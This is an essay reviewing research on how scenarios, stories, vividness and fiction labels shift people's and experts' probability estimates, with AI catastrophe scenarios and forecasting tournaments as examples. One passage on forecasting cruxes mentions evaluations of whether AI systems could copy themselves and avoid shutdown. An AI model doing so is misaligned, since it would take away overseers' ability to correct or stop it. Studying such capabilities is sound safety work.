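Naming the parts of an event reminds people of evidence that the general description didn't bring to mind, so the parts together usually have more support than the whole. Suppose a reader's support is 1 for "a recession by 2028" and 4 for "no recession". The judged probability of a recession is then 1/5, or 20%. If the reader instead considers separately a recession caused by AI layoffs, by a market crash or by anything else, with supports of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the total support for a recession is 1.5 and the judged probability rises to 1.5/5.5, or 27%.

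Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students about the causes of death in the United States. On average, the students estimated that 58% of deaths were from natural causes, but their separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%. They estimated 32% for unnatural causes as a whole, but their separate estimates for types of unnatural death added up to 53%. More than 90% of deaths were in fact natural, so estimating the causes separately brought the figure for natural causes closer to the truth and moved the figure for unnatural causes further from it. A reader whose fear of an AI crisis grows after seeing a list of its possible causes may likewise be correcting an oversight or making a new mistake.

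Sloman and colleagues showed in 2004 that unpacking a category can also lower its judged probability, if the named cases are untypical. People thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" less likely than death from "disease", although the two mean the same. The untypical examples seem to have drawn their attention away from heart disease and cancer. A scenario in which AI destroys civilisation through some exotic technology might likewise lower a reader's estimate of the chance of AI disasters in general, by drawing attention away from more ordinary ones.

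Attaching numbers to the parts can have a similar effect. In 13 experiments, Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) found that people thought an outcome less likely after learning the probabilities of the separate pathways to it. Each pathway is less probable than the outcome as a whole, and its low figure seems to pull the overall estimate down. This suggests that some readers who learned of a new 3% path to very high unemployment would lower their overall estimate instead of raising it.

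### What people remember a day later

People usually act on a scenario some time after reading it. *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, 2024) tested how well the effects of stories and statistics last. For each of three invented products, 985 participants in the main experiment guessed whether a randomly chosen review was positive (the working paper, Graeber et al., 2022, gives more detail). They started from a 50% chance, because they knew that every possible share of positive reviews was equally likely.

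For one product, participants saw a statistic, for example that 4 out of 13 randomly chosen reviews were positive. For another, they saw a single review with a story of six or seven sentences. In one story, a man called Justin gets stale fish and rude service, and decides never to go back. For the third product, participants saw nothing. They gave their estimates immediately and again a day later, and knew from the start that they could win $30 for accuracy on either day.

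At first the statistics moved estimates slightly more than the stories did, by 20.6 percentage points compared with 18.3. Both figures were close to what Bayes' rule gives for the numbers alone. A day later the effect of the statistics had fallen by 73%, to 5.6 points, and that of the stories by 32%, to 12.3 points. Participants had learned nothing new overnight, so the change must have come from memory. They correctly remembered what kind of information they had seen, and whether it was good or bad, for 61% of the stories but only 27% of the statistics.

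Graeber and colleagues think that statistics are easy to forget because they resemble each other. Someone trying to remember a restaurant's figure may recall a video game's instead, or nothing, while the stale fish can belong only to the restaurant. Further experiments support this explanation. The gap between stories and statistics grew when people had to keep track of six products instead of one. Stories that resembled each other lost more of their effect. Asking people to imagine a typical review when they saw a statistic made its effect last longer, without changing their first estimate. Strong emotion was less important, since people still remembered 49% of the stories with neutral content.

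Readers of the statistics made the larger mistake here, because they forgot good evidence. The danger comes when a story and a statistic disagree. If someone sees a good review with a story and a poor average for the same product, and the two effects simply add up, their estimate is 2 points below 50% at first but nearly 7 points above it a day later. The same could happen with a scenario that comes with a low probability, such as a 5% chance of mass layoffs. The reader takes both into account on the day, but a day later may remember the layoffs and not the 5%. In a column on the website of RIETI, a Japanese research institute, Graeber and colleagues advise giving people statistics close to the moment when they will act on them, and supporting the statistics with anecdotes that fit.

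A story can also keep affecting people's estimates after they learn that it is irrelevant. Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026), in *Learning From False Stories*, asked 1,500 people to estimate what share of analysts had a good opinion of an invented company. Participants saw one analyst's verdict, either alone or with a short story supporting it. Some then learned that the verdict was about a different company, so their estimates should have returned to 50%. The estimates stayed about 1 percentage point away from 50% when people had seen only the verdict, but 4.2 points away when they had also seen a story, and those who had seen a story were more confident in their estimates. Neutral stories had no such effect.

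A shift from 50% to about 54% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of less than 1.2. Lingering effects of this size could explain only a small part of the ratio of about 13 that United Airlines' share price implied after the false bankruptcy report.

### The dispute over vividness

In 1982 Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory experiments on vividness and persuasion and concluded that the vividness effect was "weak if existent at all". Concrete language and pictures usually persuaded people no better than duller versions of the same message. Individual cases often had more influence than statistics, but vividness may not be the reason, since people tend to neglect statistics even when they are shown nothing vivid alongside them.

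Taylor and Thompson also pointed out that participants in a laboratory have to read whatever they are given. Outside the laboratory, people read vivid text and skip dull text. Citrini's memo went viral, and the Federal Reserve's harsher stress test didn't. Vividness may matter mainly because it gets people to read a scenario, and an experiment can't detect this effect if everyone has to read the text.

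Vividness can also make a message less convincing, and often it has no effect. Kisielius and Sternthal (1986), in *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, tried to explain why the results vary. In their account, vivid details lead people to think of other things they know about the subject, and the effect depends on whether those things are favourable to the message. A vivid story about a robot uprising might persuade a reader who is reminded of a recent accident, but put off one who is reminded of a bad film.

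*Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) statistically combined the results of 43 experiments with 7,575 participants. On average, vivid messages changed attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations more than dull ones, and intentions to act by 0.39. An effect of 0.31 means the average person in the vivid group was more persuaded than about 62% of the other group, compared with 50% if vividness had no effect.

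The true effect is probably smaller. Without the most extreme results, the figure for attitudes drops to 0.17, or about 57% instead of 62%. Blondé and Girandola also had to leave out experiments that reported no significant effect without giving averages, and those results would have lowered the estimate. The small experiments tended to report larger effects, which is what we would expect if journals tended to print only positive findings. Blondé and Girandola thought this publication bias was unlikely because their tests for it narrowly missed statistical significance. Vividness also changed attitudes less when the topic was unpleasant, as it is in a scenario about an AI disaster.

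Two other meta-analyses compared stories with statistics. Zebregs and colleagues found in 2015 that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on people's intentions. In 2020 Freling and colleagues found that statistics usually persuaded better, but anecdotes did better when people were emotionally involved, for example because a threat was severe or might affect them personally. AI risk scenarios often describe such threats, so the average result may understate the scenarios' influence.

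People also seem to overestimate how persuasive vividness is. In two experiments that Blondé and Girandola describe, participants rated a vivid message as more persuasive than a dull one, although it didn't change their own attitudes any more. A trader who makes this mistake could sell after a vivid essay appears because they expect its style to frighten everyone else, even if the style changed nobody's estimate of the danger.

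### Risks that have not happened yet

Justin's dinner and Linda's career are already settled, whereas AI scenarios describe dangers that may never arise. One clear benefit of these scenarios is that they help people think of more dangers. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) sorted the harms that participants named into 17 kinds. In the group that saw no story, worse health, loss of services and breaches of privacy accounted for 79% of the answers. People who read a story gave answers spread more widely across the kinds, and those who also discussed it had the widest spread.

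The study measures this spread with entropy, which can be converted into a number of equally common kinds of harm. People without a story named the equivalent of about 5 kinds, readers about 8, and those who also discussed the story about 13. This is good evidence that stories can supply possibilities people had overlooked, but it doesn't show how probable those possibilities are.

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a story about one's own life makes a distant risk feel closer. Participants answered questions about themselves, then spent six or seven minutes writing a story with an AI system. The system wrote an opening based on their answers and suggested how to continue whenever they paused. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, the story was about waiting 14 months for a specialist because the government had cut grants for training doctors. In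 a second, with 894 people, it was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted the participant's day.

The researchers compared people who used the As-If Machine to write about the study's subject with people given a ready-made story on the same general subject, and with people who used the machine to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows how many standard deviations higher the first group scored.

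| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt | Ready-made story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk felt | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for the policy | Ready-made story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for the policy | Unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

The risk felt closer by almost the same amount in both experiments, but attitudes changed much more in the second, on satellites, than in the first, on science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people had already made up their minds about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. This is plausible, since attitudes in the first experiment changed mainly among people who knew little about the subject. But the researchers also asked different attitude questions in the second experiment, after answers to the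 two in the first had barely changed. They didn't vary how settled people's views were, so they can't rule out that other differences between the experiments explain the result.

Comparisons with the ready-made stories are also hard to interpret. The story for science funding was about a new treatment that cured a girl's cancer, so the two groups' material differed in events as well as form. The researchers measured everything straight after the writing, so the results don't show whether the effects would last even a day.

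Participants' comments show why adding detail is risky for an author. In the first experiment, the 14-month wait was among both the most common points of praise and the most common complaints. It helped some people picture the problem but gave others a specific claim to reject. In the second experiment, the most common complaint was that the story was implausible, and one person called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Others became so absorbed in their own predicament that they stopped thinking about the policy.

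A scenario can raise people's sense of closeness or concern without changing their forecasts. The questions about closeness asked, for example, whether people could clearly imagine how funding cuts might affect them. Someone can clearly imagine a satellite attack and still give it a 1% chance of happening in the next decade. They can also reasonably be very concerned about that 1%, because concern should depend on how bad an event would be as well as how likely it is.

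The largest experiments on stories about AI catastrophe come closer to measuring probability. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three surveys with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They tested the common complaint that talk of human extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none.

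Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first survey and 0.25 in the third. The rise on a ten-point scale was 0.31 points, but it was no longer significant after correcting for the large number of tests. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second survey, people who saw them rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which was just short of significance after the correction. The larger third survey found no such effect.

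These results count against the idea that individual readers have a fixed amount of worry to divide among risks. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the results don't show whether talk of extinction diverts research funding or regulators' attention. A rise in concern also doesn't mean that people will act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and communications groups, argue that messages about extinction have failed to mobilise the public, and that people respond more to nearer harms such as losing their jobs.

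The wording of the questions matters for judging whether such stories change forecasts. The "capability" question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the harm. This mixes two questions, since a person can believe that AI could cause a catastrophe but almost certainly won't. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the problem after the first survey and added separate ratings of how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. People gave existential risks about the same impact score as immediate harms, which shows how little a ten-point scale can capture.

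In all the groups, people thought existential outcomes were less likely than immediate harms. But the article doesn't report how much the existential headlines changed people's ratings of how likely a catastrophe was, and that is the closest measure in these experiments to a change in probability. Hoes and Gilardi have published their data, so anyone can calculate the change.

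## Does labelling a story as fiction weaken its effect?

Many AI scenarios come with a notice such as Citrini's "a scenario, not a prediction", but the story may still change what readers believe. Psychologists have studied a similar problem by giving people the same story under different labels.

### One murder, three labels

Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, proposed that stories persuade by absorbing the reader, which they called transportation. An absorbed reader concentrates on the story, pictures its events, reacts emotionally, and may be less aware of real-world facts that contradict it. Green and Brock measured absorption with 15 questions, such as whether readers could easily picture the events and whether their minds had wandered.

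In the researchers' first three experiments, 440 undergraduates read "Murder at the Mall", a true story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death. The researchers told some students it was a newspaper report and others it was a short story, and in the third experiment they told another group it was a doctor's dream. The label made no overall difference to students' absorption or beliefs. But the more absorbed students were more likely to hold beliefs that fitted the story, such as that stabbings are common. When asked to circle anything that rang false, the more absorbed half circled about 4 passages on average, while the others circled more than 10.

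One explanation is that many students had forgotten the label. In each of these experiments, about a third of them answered wrongly or didn't know when asked about it afterwards, and the most common mistake was to think that the fiction was true. So in a fourth experiment, which used a gentler story about a boy and his dog stranded on an iceberg, students had to state the label before reading. Only one of the 84 people in the fiction group got it wrong later, and the label still made no difference. Instructions on how to read had more effect. Students told to look for words too difficult for a ten-year-old were less absorbed, and their beliefs changed less.

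The fourth experiment was too small to show that labels do nothing. Reading the story moved beliefs by about 0.4 standard deviations compared with not reading it. With around 80 readers for each label, the experiment had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a label that halved this effect.

It is also unclear that the label should have made much difference. A single real murder is very weak evidence of how often people are stabbed in shopping malls, and an invented one is only slightly weaker. Sensible readers of either version would hardly have changed their estimates. If the two groups made a mistake, it was that both changed their estimates too much.

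### A story exposed as a lie

Appel and Malečkar (2012), in *The Influence of Paratext on Narrative Persuasion*, tried a much stronger label. They gave members of a British online panel a shorter version of the murder story, presented as a news article, as fiction or as a fake. They told the third group that the author had claimed the story was true and later admitted it was a lie. A control group read an unrelated story. In a separate survey, 135 students rated how trustworthy they expected each type of story to be. The table shows the average answers.

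| Label | Expected trustworthiness (1–5) | Absorption (1–7) | Belief that psychiatric patients are dangerous (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| News article | 4.15 | 4.41 | 4.79 |
| Fiction | 2.71 | 4.28 | 4.94 |
| Fake | 1.70 | 3.85 | 4.46 |
| None (unrelated story) | – | 4.06 | 3.90 |

Readers of the fiction version were at least as persuaded as readers of the news version. Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain why the labels had so little effect, because the students clearly knew that fiction is less reliable than news. Labelling the story as fake did weaken it, but the beliefs of readers who knew it was a lie still shifted a little over half as much as those of readers who thought it was ordinary fiction.

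The difference between fake and fiction was statistically significant, but the difference between fake and news was not, except among people who enjoy thinking hard. Each version had only 36 to 40 readers, and all of them read the same story, so the exact proportions may not hold elsewhere. Still, any large shift in response to a known lie is hard to justify. The best defence is that the story reminded people of a danger they already had reason to believe in, which a lie can do as well as the truth.

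Labels that name the author may matter even less. In 2025 Isabel Gallegos and colleagues had about 1,600 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policies. The arguments moved support by almost 10 percentage points on average, and the effect did not differ significantly whether they were attributed to an AI, a human expert or nobody. Readers aren't necessarily wrong to disregard the label, because they can judge an argument without knowing who made it.

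### False facts in fiction

Scenarios also make claims about the present. Citrini's essay, for example, put white-collar work at half of all jobs and described a fall in the price of Discover shares, which no longer existed. The label "a scenario, not a prediction" applies to the events of 2028 and doesn't help readers tell which present-day details are accurate.

People readily learn false facts from fiction. In *Learning Facts From Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) had people read short stories and then take a general knowledge test. Participants gave wrong answers they had picked up from the stories. They knew they were using the stories, but reading them also made participants more likely to think they had known the false facts before the experiment. Someone who thinks they already knew a fact has no reason to doubt it because the story was labelled fiction, even if they remember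 the label.

Knowing the subject offers limited protection. Prentice, Gerrig and Bailis (1997), in *What readers bring to the processing of fictional texts*, found that a story containing weak, unsupported claims changed students' beliefs if it was set at another school, but not if it was set at their own. They concluded that readers accept what they read unless they make an effort to disbelieve it, and that a familiar setting prompts this effort. Later experiments found that beliefs changed in both settings, which casts doubt on the role of familiarity. *Creating illusions of knowledge* (2013) reports that people learned errors just as easily when they had known the right answer beforehand, even if they had been highly confident of it.

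General warnings don't seem to help either. When Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning errors from fiction*, warned students that the stories contained errors, the students relied on the stories just as much. Using simpler stories, which should have left readers more attention for spotting errors, made no difference. Having students press a key whenever they noticed an error did help. On the test, they repeated only about 5% of the errors they had noticed, according to the blog OnFiction (2013). So readers can reject false claims if something makes them check each one, which a notice at the top of the page doesn't do.

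Warnings have worked better in research on eyewitnesses, where people see an event and then receive a misleading account of it. A meta-analysis by Hartmut Blank and Céline Launay, cited in *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event*, found that warnings reduce the resulting memory errors. Warnings that identify the misleading details work better than general ones, according to *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment*. But a warned eyewitness can check the account against their own memory of the event, which isn't possible for a reader who never knew whether Discover still had shares.

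Fazio, Dolan and Marsh found in *Learning misinformation from fictional sources* (2015) that people learned more false facts from a list of sentences than from a coherent story, although they rated the story as more engaging. Absorption therefore probably isn't what makes people learn false facts. People following a plot seem to pay less attention to incidental details, so rewriting a scenario as a dry list might make its false details more memorable.

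### Two weeks later

A label could also work at first and then wear off. Psychologists use the term "sleeper effect" for a message becoming more persuasive with time, typically because people remember what it said but forget why they distrusted it. Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, looked for this effect with a 19-page story about a student's kidnapping. The characters mention 16 supposed facts, and half are false, such as the claim that exercise weakens the heart and lungs. Some participants answered questions about these facts straight after reading, and others did so two weeks later. A control group read an unrelated story.

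The false claims lowered belief in the corresponding truths by 0.34 points on a nine-point scale among people tested right after reading, and by 0.61 points among those tested two weeks later. People were also less sure of their answers just after reading false claims, but the later group showed little sign of this doubt.

The evidence for growth is weaker than these averages suggest. Each group had only 29 readers. The statistically significant result was the wider gap between the effects of true and false claims in the later group, partly because that group believed the true claims slightly more. Judging by the standard errors, the increase from 0.34 to 0.61, taken by itself, could easily be due to chance. Even so, the effect of the false claims clearly lasted two weeks. Graeber and colleagues' stories, by contrast, lost about a third of their effect in a day, but they carried no fiction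 label that readers could forget.

Appel and Richter didn't compare labels, so they couldn't confirm that readers at first distrusted the story because it was fiction and later forgot to do so. They suggest testing this by reminding people of the source just before they answer. If the reminder removed the story's later effect, authors and journalists would have good reason to repeat a disclaimer whenever they return to a scenario.

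### The War of the Worlds

The most famous story about people ignoring a fiction label is largely a legend. On 30 October 1938, Orson Welles's theatre company performed *The War of the Worlds*, H. G. Wells's novel about a Martian invasion, on CBS radio, much of it as news bulletins. An announcer introduced the programme as a play, but listeners weren't told again until about 40 minutes later. Newspapers reported mass panic the next day. In *The Invasion from Mars* (1940), the psychologist Hadley Cantril estimated that about six million people heard the broadcast and at least a million of them were frightened.

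In 2013 the media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow argued that the panic had been "so tiny as to be practically immeasurable". A ratings company had telephoned 5,000 households that evening, and only 2% said they were listening to the play, while none said they were listening to news. Cantril's estimate relied on a survey taken about six weeks later, when people had read the headlines, and it counted listeners who had only been disturbed or excited as having panicked. Newspapers were also losing advertising to radio, so they had a motive to make it look irresponsible. A. Brad Schwartz, who read around 2,000 letters from listeners for *Broadcast Hysteria* (2015), found that some people had been terrified but very few had fled their homes.

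Cantril's book has some better evidence about labels. In a survey for CBS, about 20% of people who had listened from the beginning said they had taken the play for news, compared with 63% of those who had tuned in late. The opening announcement probably explains part of the difference. But those who listened from the start may also have been regular listeners who expected a play, so the comparison could exaggerate how much the announcement helped.

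People can also come across an AI scenario without seeing its disclaimer. Citrini put its disclaimer in a preface, so a screenshot of one of the essay's invented Bloomberg headlines would leave it out. The old article about United Airlines misled traders in a similar way, because they saw a summary without the date.

### Disclaimers and forecasts

The radio listeners were wrong about what was happening at that moment. Readers of Citrini's memo in February 2026 could not have made that mistake, because its story was set in June 2028. Its disclaimer told them not to treat the story as the authors' forecast.

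The disclaimer should change how far some readers move their estimates. Suppose a reader gives an AI-driven crisis a 5% chance and would treat a Citrini forecast of one as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2. Without the disclaimer, the reader might mistake the memo for a forecast and move to about 9.5%. With it, they should stay at 5% unless they learn something from the argument itself. Because readers can learn from the argument, an essay that changes their estimates despite its disclaimer hasn't necessarily misled them.

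We can't tell from existing experiments whether real readers make this distinction, because nearly all the experiments measured general attitudes or knowledge of facts. Green and Brock came closest to asking for a probability when they asked how often someone is stabbed to death at a mall in Ohio. They offered eight options, from once every 50 years to once a week, and combined the answers with answers to a similar question about the whole country. Absorbed readers gave higher estimates. In the first experiment, among students who remembered the label, those who thought the story was fiction gave *higher* estimates than those who thought it was news. This is probably a fluke, since it didn't recur in the next two experiments.

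This would be fairly easy to test directly. Researchers could give three groups the same AI scenario, labelled as a forecast, labelled as a scenario with a disclaimer, or unlabelled, and ask for the probability of one event in it, such as unemployment above 10% by a given date. They could ask again two weeks later, after reminding half of the participants what the label had said. A fourth group should read only the scenario's argument in plain prose, to show how much of the change in people's estimates comes from the argument, which a disclaimer gives them no reason to discount.

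## How scenarios change the judgments of experts and forecasters

Most people in the experiments so far had little practice in estimating probabilities. Governments and investors pay more attention to people who forecast for a living, but scenarios can change these forecasters' estimates too. In tests since the 1980s, adding a single clause to a scenario has raised professionals' probability estimates, and listing possible futures has made experts contradict themselves. However, people who disagreed about AI risk barely changed their views after arguing for weeks.

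### Professional forecasters and the invasion of Poland

In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman ran a test with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their own work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. As with Linda, the more detailed claim can't be the more probable one. But the average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with the invasion. (These are geometric means, which stop a few large answers from swamping many tiny ones.)

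The forecasters made a similar but smaller error about oil. They put the probability of a 30% fall in American oil consumption at 0.22%, but at 0.36% when the question added a dramatic rise in oil prices. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that the gap was smaller because anyone who imagines a large fall in oil use already thinks of high prices. The invasion of Poland was a less obvious cause, so mentioning it made more difference.

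Each forecaster saw only one version of a question, so none of them contradicted themselves. This leaves room for the objection that a detail in a question can be useful information. Suppose one group has a minute to estimate the probability that 8,633 is not a prime number, and they say 60%. Another group has a minute to judge the claim that 8,633 is not prime and that 89 divides it. They can check that 89 times 97 is 8,633, and say 100%. The second group gives a higher probability to a more specific claim, but neither group has made a mistake.

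The objection has some force in the Polish case. Some of the first group may have overlooked that an invasion could lead to a diplomatic break, and a forecaster might also assume that the researchers had a reason to mention Poland. But Poland had been under martial law since December 1981, and newspapers had long discussed a Soviet invasion, so professionals can't have learned much from the question. They also couldn't check the claim as they could a multiplication.

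Describing how the crisis might start more than tripled the estimate, but we can't tell which group was wrong. If 0.47% was about right for the invasion and the suspension together, the first group should have given the suspension at least 0.47%, and they erred by overlooking Poland. If 0.14% was about right, the story misled the second group. Neither event happened in 1983, but that does little to help us choose between two estimates below 1%.

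### When the possible futures add up to more than 100%

The psychologist Philip Tetlock (not the Tetlock who measured stale news) spent two decades collecting forecasts from experts on politics and economics. In some exercises in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), experts worked through a tree of possible futures and estimated the probability of each branch. One tree was about whether Quebec would leave Canada. The branches excluded each other and covered every possibility, so their probabilities should have totaled 1, but after the exercise they totaled considerably more.

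As an invented example, suppose an expert gives Quebec a 70% chance of staying in Canada and a 30% chance of leaving. The expert then considers three ways of leaving, and gives them 20%, 15% and 10%, and three ways of staying, and gives them 40%, 35% and 15%. Each figure sounds reasonable alone, but they add up to 45% for leaving and 90% for staying, or 135% in total. Exactly one of the six scenarios will come true, so the expert has overestimated their probabilities by a total of 35 percentage points. This is the unpacking effect from the causes-of-death study, here affecting an expert's estimates on both sides of a question.

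The expert can repair the estimates by dividing each one by the total:

corrected probability of leaving = 45% ÷ 135% = 33%

This is close to the original 30%, because the expert had gone into equal detail about staying and leaving. If the expert had listed only the ways of leaving, the estimates would have been 45% for leaving and 70% for staying. Dividing by the new total of 115% gives leaving a 39% chance, so the correction no longer removes most of the error. A reader of an essay about an AI crisis has likewise seen only one outcome in detail, unless they have also read an equally detailed account of a decade without a crisis, which hardly anyone writes.

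Tetlock distinguished "hedgehogs", experts who explain most events with one big idea, from "foxes", who combine many ideas and doubt all of them. Foxes, the more open-minded group, were generally the better forecasters, but the scenario exercises inflated their probabilities more. A hedgehog can dismiss any scenario that doesn't fit the big idea, while a fox can see how almost any scenario might happen. Taking other possibilities seriously usually helps forecasters, but here it led the foxes to give too much probability to too many futures.

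Imagining alternatives can also correct people's tendency to see past events as more inevitable than they were. Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow asked experts to think through ways the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 could have ended differently, and afterwards the experts judged those outcomes more probable. Some increase may be an improvement, but the exercise can raise the probabilities too much, and some of the experts also ended up with inconsistent judgments.

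### Scenarios next to data

Advocates of scenario planning hope that several contrasting stories about the market will make company forecasters less confident, and perhaps more accurate. Steven Schnaars and Martin Topol tested this in 1987 by giving people past sales data with or without a set of scenarios. The scenarios didn't improve the forecasts, and they seemed to increase confidence.

Paul Goodwin, Sinan Gönül and Dilek Önkal found in 2019 that scenarios can make forecasts worse. Participants forecast demand for products and decided how much to produce. Some saw only past demand, while others also received an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario. Those with scenarios made less accurate forecasts, and their production decisions were further from the best choice.

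Suppose demand for a product varies randomly around 100 units a month and was 120 last month. The best forecast for next month is still about 100. Participants in this position tended to believe the optimistic scenario, because it fitted the recent high figure, and to discount the pessimistic one. When the last figure was low, they did the reverse. The two scenarios therefore didn't balance each other, and participants gave the latest figure too much weight. Similarly, giving readers both an optimistic and a pessimistic AI scenario may not balance their views if one scenario matches recent news.

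Other results are more favourable to scenarios, particularly when people forecast ranges. People asked for a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer usually give one that is far too narrow. Paul Schoemaker reported in 1993 that working with scenarios could widen people's ranges, although implausibly extreme scenarios could narrow them. Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek found in 1996 that reading scenarios made people more confident in their forecasts, but that conflicting scenarios also led them to give wider ranges. These findings may be consistent, because someone who widens a range has good reason to be more confident that it contains the answer.

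Scenarios also seem to help people choose between plans. In 2013 Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found that scenario planning made management students less sensitive to whether a problem was described in terms of gains or losses. In 2015 Shardul Phadnis and colleagues ran field experiments with experts on long-term transport investments. After working with a scenario, experts judged an investment more favorably if it would be useful in that scenario and less favorably if it wouldn't. Those who used several scenarios came to prefer more flexible investments.

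The favourable results for scenarios mostly concern noticing weaknesses in a plan or getting a better sense of how uncertain the future is. For example, a planner can notice that the emergency generator is in the basement without knowing the probability of a flood. The experiments give little reason to expect a scenario to improve the planner's estimate of that probability.

### Long arguments about AI risk

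In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who had made unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. For four months, the participants estimated the risks of disasters such as nuclear war and pandemics and tried to persuade each other. At the end, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. The institute reported that forecasts converged very little over the tournament.

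One possible reason was that participants had to consider too many risks to discuss AI properly. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute therefore ran a smaller project on AI alone, an "adversarial collaboration" in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two AI experts. The concerned group had 11 AI experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. The two groups spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The table shows each group's median probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the collapse of civilisation, by 2100.

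| Group | Before | After | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 1.20 |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 0.75 |

The concerned group's odds were 333 times the sceptics' at the start and still 208 times at the end. Even this small convergence overstates the arguments' effect, because many participants said something else had changed their minds.

The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so neither laziness nor misunderstanding explains the result. The groups also agreed about much of the technology. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

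Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates most. One of the best was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that one of the top cruxes would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. Most of their disagreement was about things nobody will observe by 2030.

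The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly. They doubted long theoretical arguments about the future, but said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would shift their views. The concerned group started from the many species that died out after humans arrived, and gave theoretical arguments more weight. A commenter on the institute's summary sided with the sceptics, arguing that an argument that fails to persuade careful people with good forecasting records is probably not strong enough to outweigh the poor record of such arguments in general. That is a fair point, but superforecasters earned their records mostly on questions that were resolved within a year or so, and nobody has a record of forecasting the effects of machines more capable than people.

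### Why experts moved in one design and not in the other

A few words changed the Istanbul forecasters' answers by a factor of more than three, while weeks of argument changed the AI sceptics' odds by a factor of 1.2. These results are compatible because the studies differed in almost every important respect.

Few people in Istanbul probably had an estimate of a diplomatic break ready, so most had to produce one on the spot from whatever came to mind. In the AI project, everyone began by writing down a number, and many had defended their position for years. Some people may stick to a number they have already given just to be consistent. More importantly, the participants had probably already heard most of the other side's arguments. Someone who has already allowed for an argument should not change their estimate when they hear it again, just as a share price should not fall twice on the same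 news.

Participants in the AI project also heard both sides. An alarming scenario can raise an estimate and a good rebuttal can lower it again, leaving no net change. Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters got no rebuttal, like someone who reads an AI essay and nothing else.

Estimates of small probabilities are especially easy to move when people have no settled view. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) cites an example from the institute's own work in 2023. When people gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When they gave it as "1 in" some number, with examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. The first answer is 750,000 times the second. No scenario in the experiments had an effect nearly as large as this change of format.

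So expertise may protect people less than having already thought about the exact question. A good test would give a scenario to some AI experts with no published estimate of the risk and a plain summary to others, then immediately ask them all for a probability. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) tried something similar, with four interventions, including a control, in a survey of 111 AI experts. Only 87 continued past that point. If they were evenly divided, each intervention had about 22 people, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

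Experts revise their views of AI over time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares forecasts of AI's impact by 2040 that the same people gave nine months apart. They used a scale on which 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast. The superforecasters moved further than the experts, which fits the sceptics' claim that they would respond to events. But AI models, news and scenarios all changed during those months, so the comparison can't show what caused the revisions.

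### The expert panel's three futures

Researchers also use scenarios as answer options in surveys, where the descriptions may affect the results. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced LEAP, a monthly survey of 339 experts from research, industry and policy, along with superforecasters and members of the public. One of its first questions described three levels of AI progress by the end of 2030, each in several paragraphs of concrete detail.

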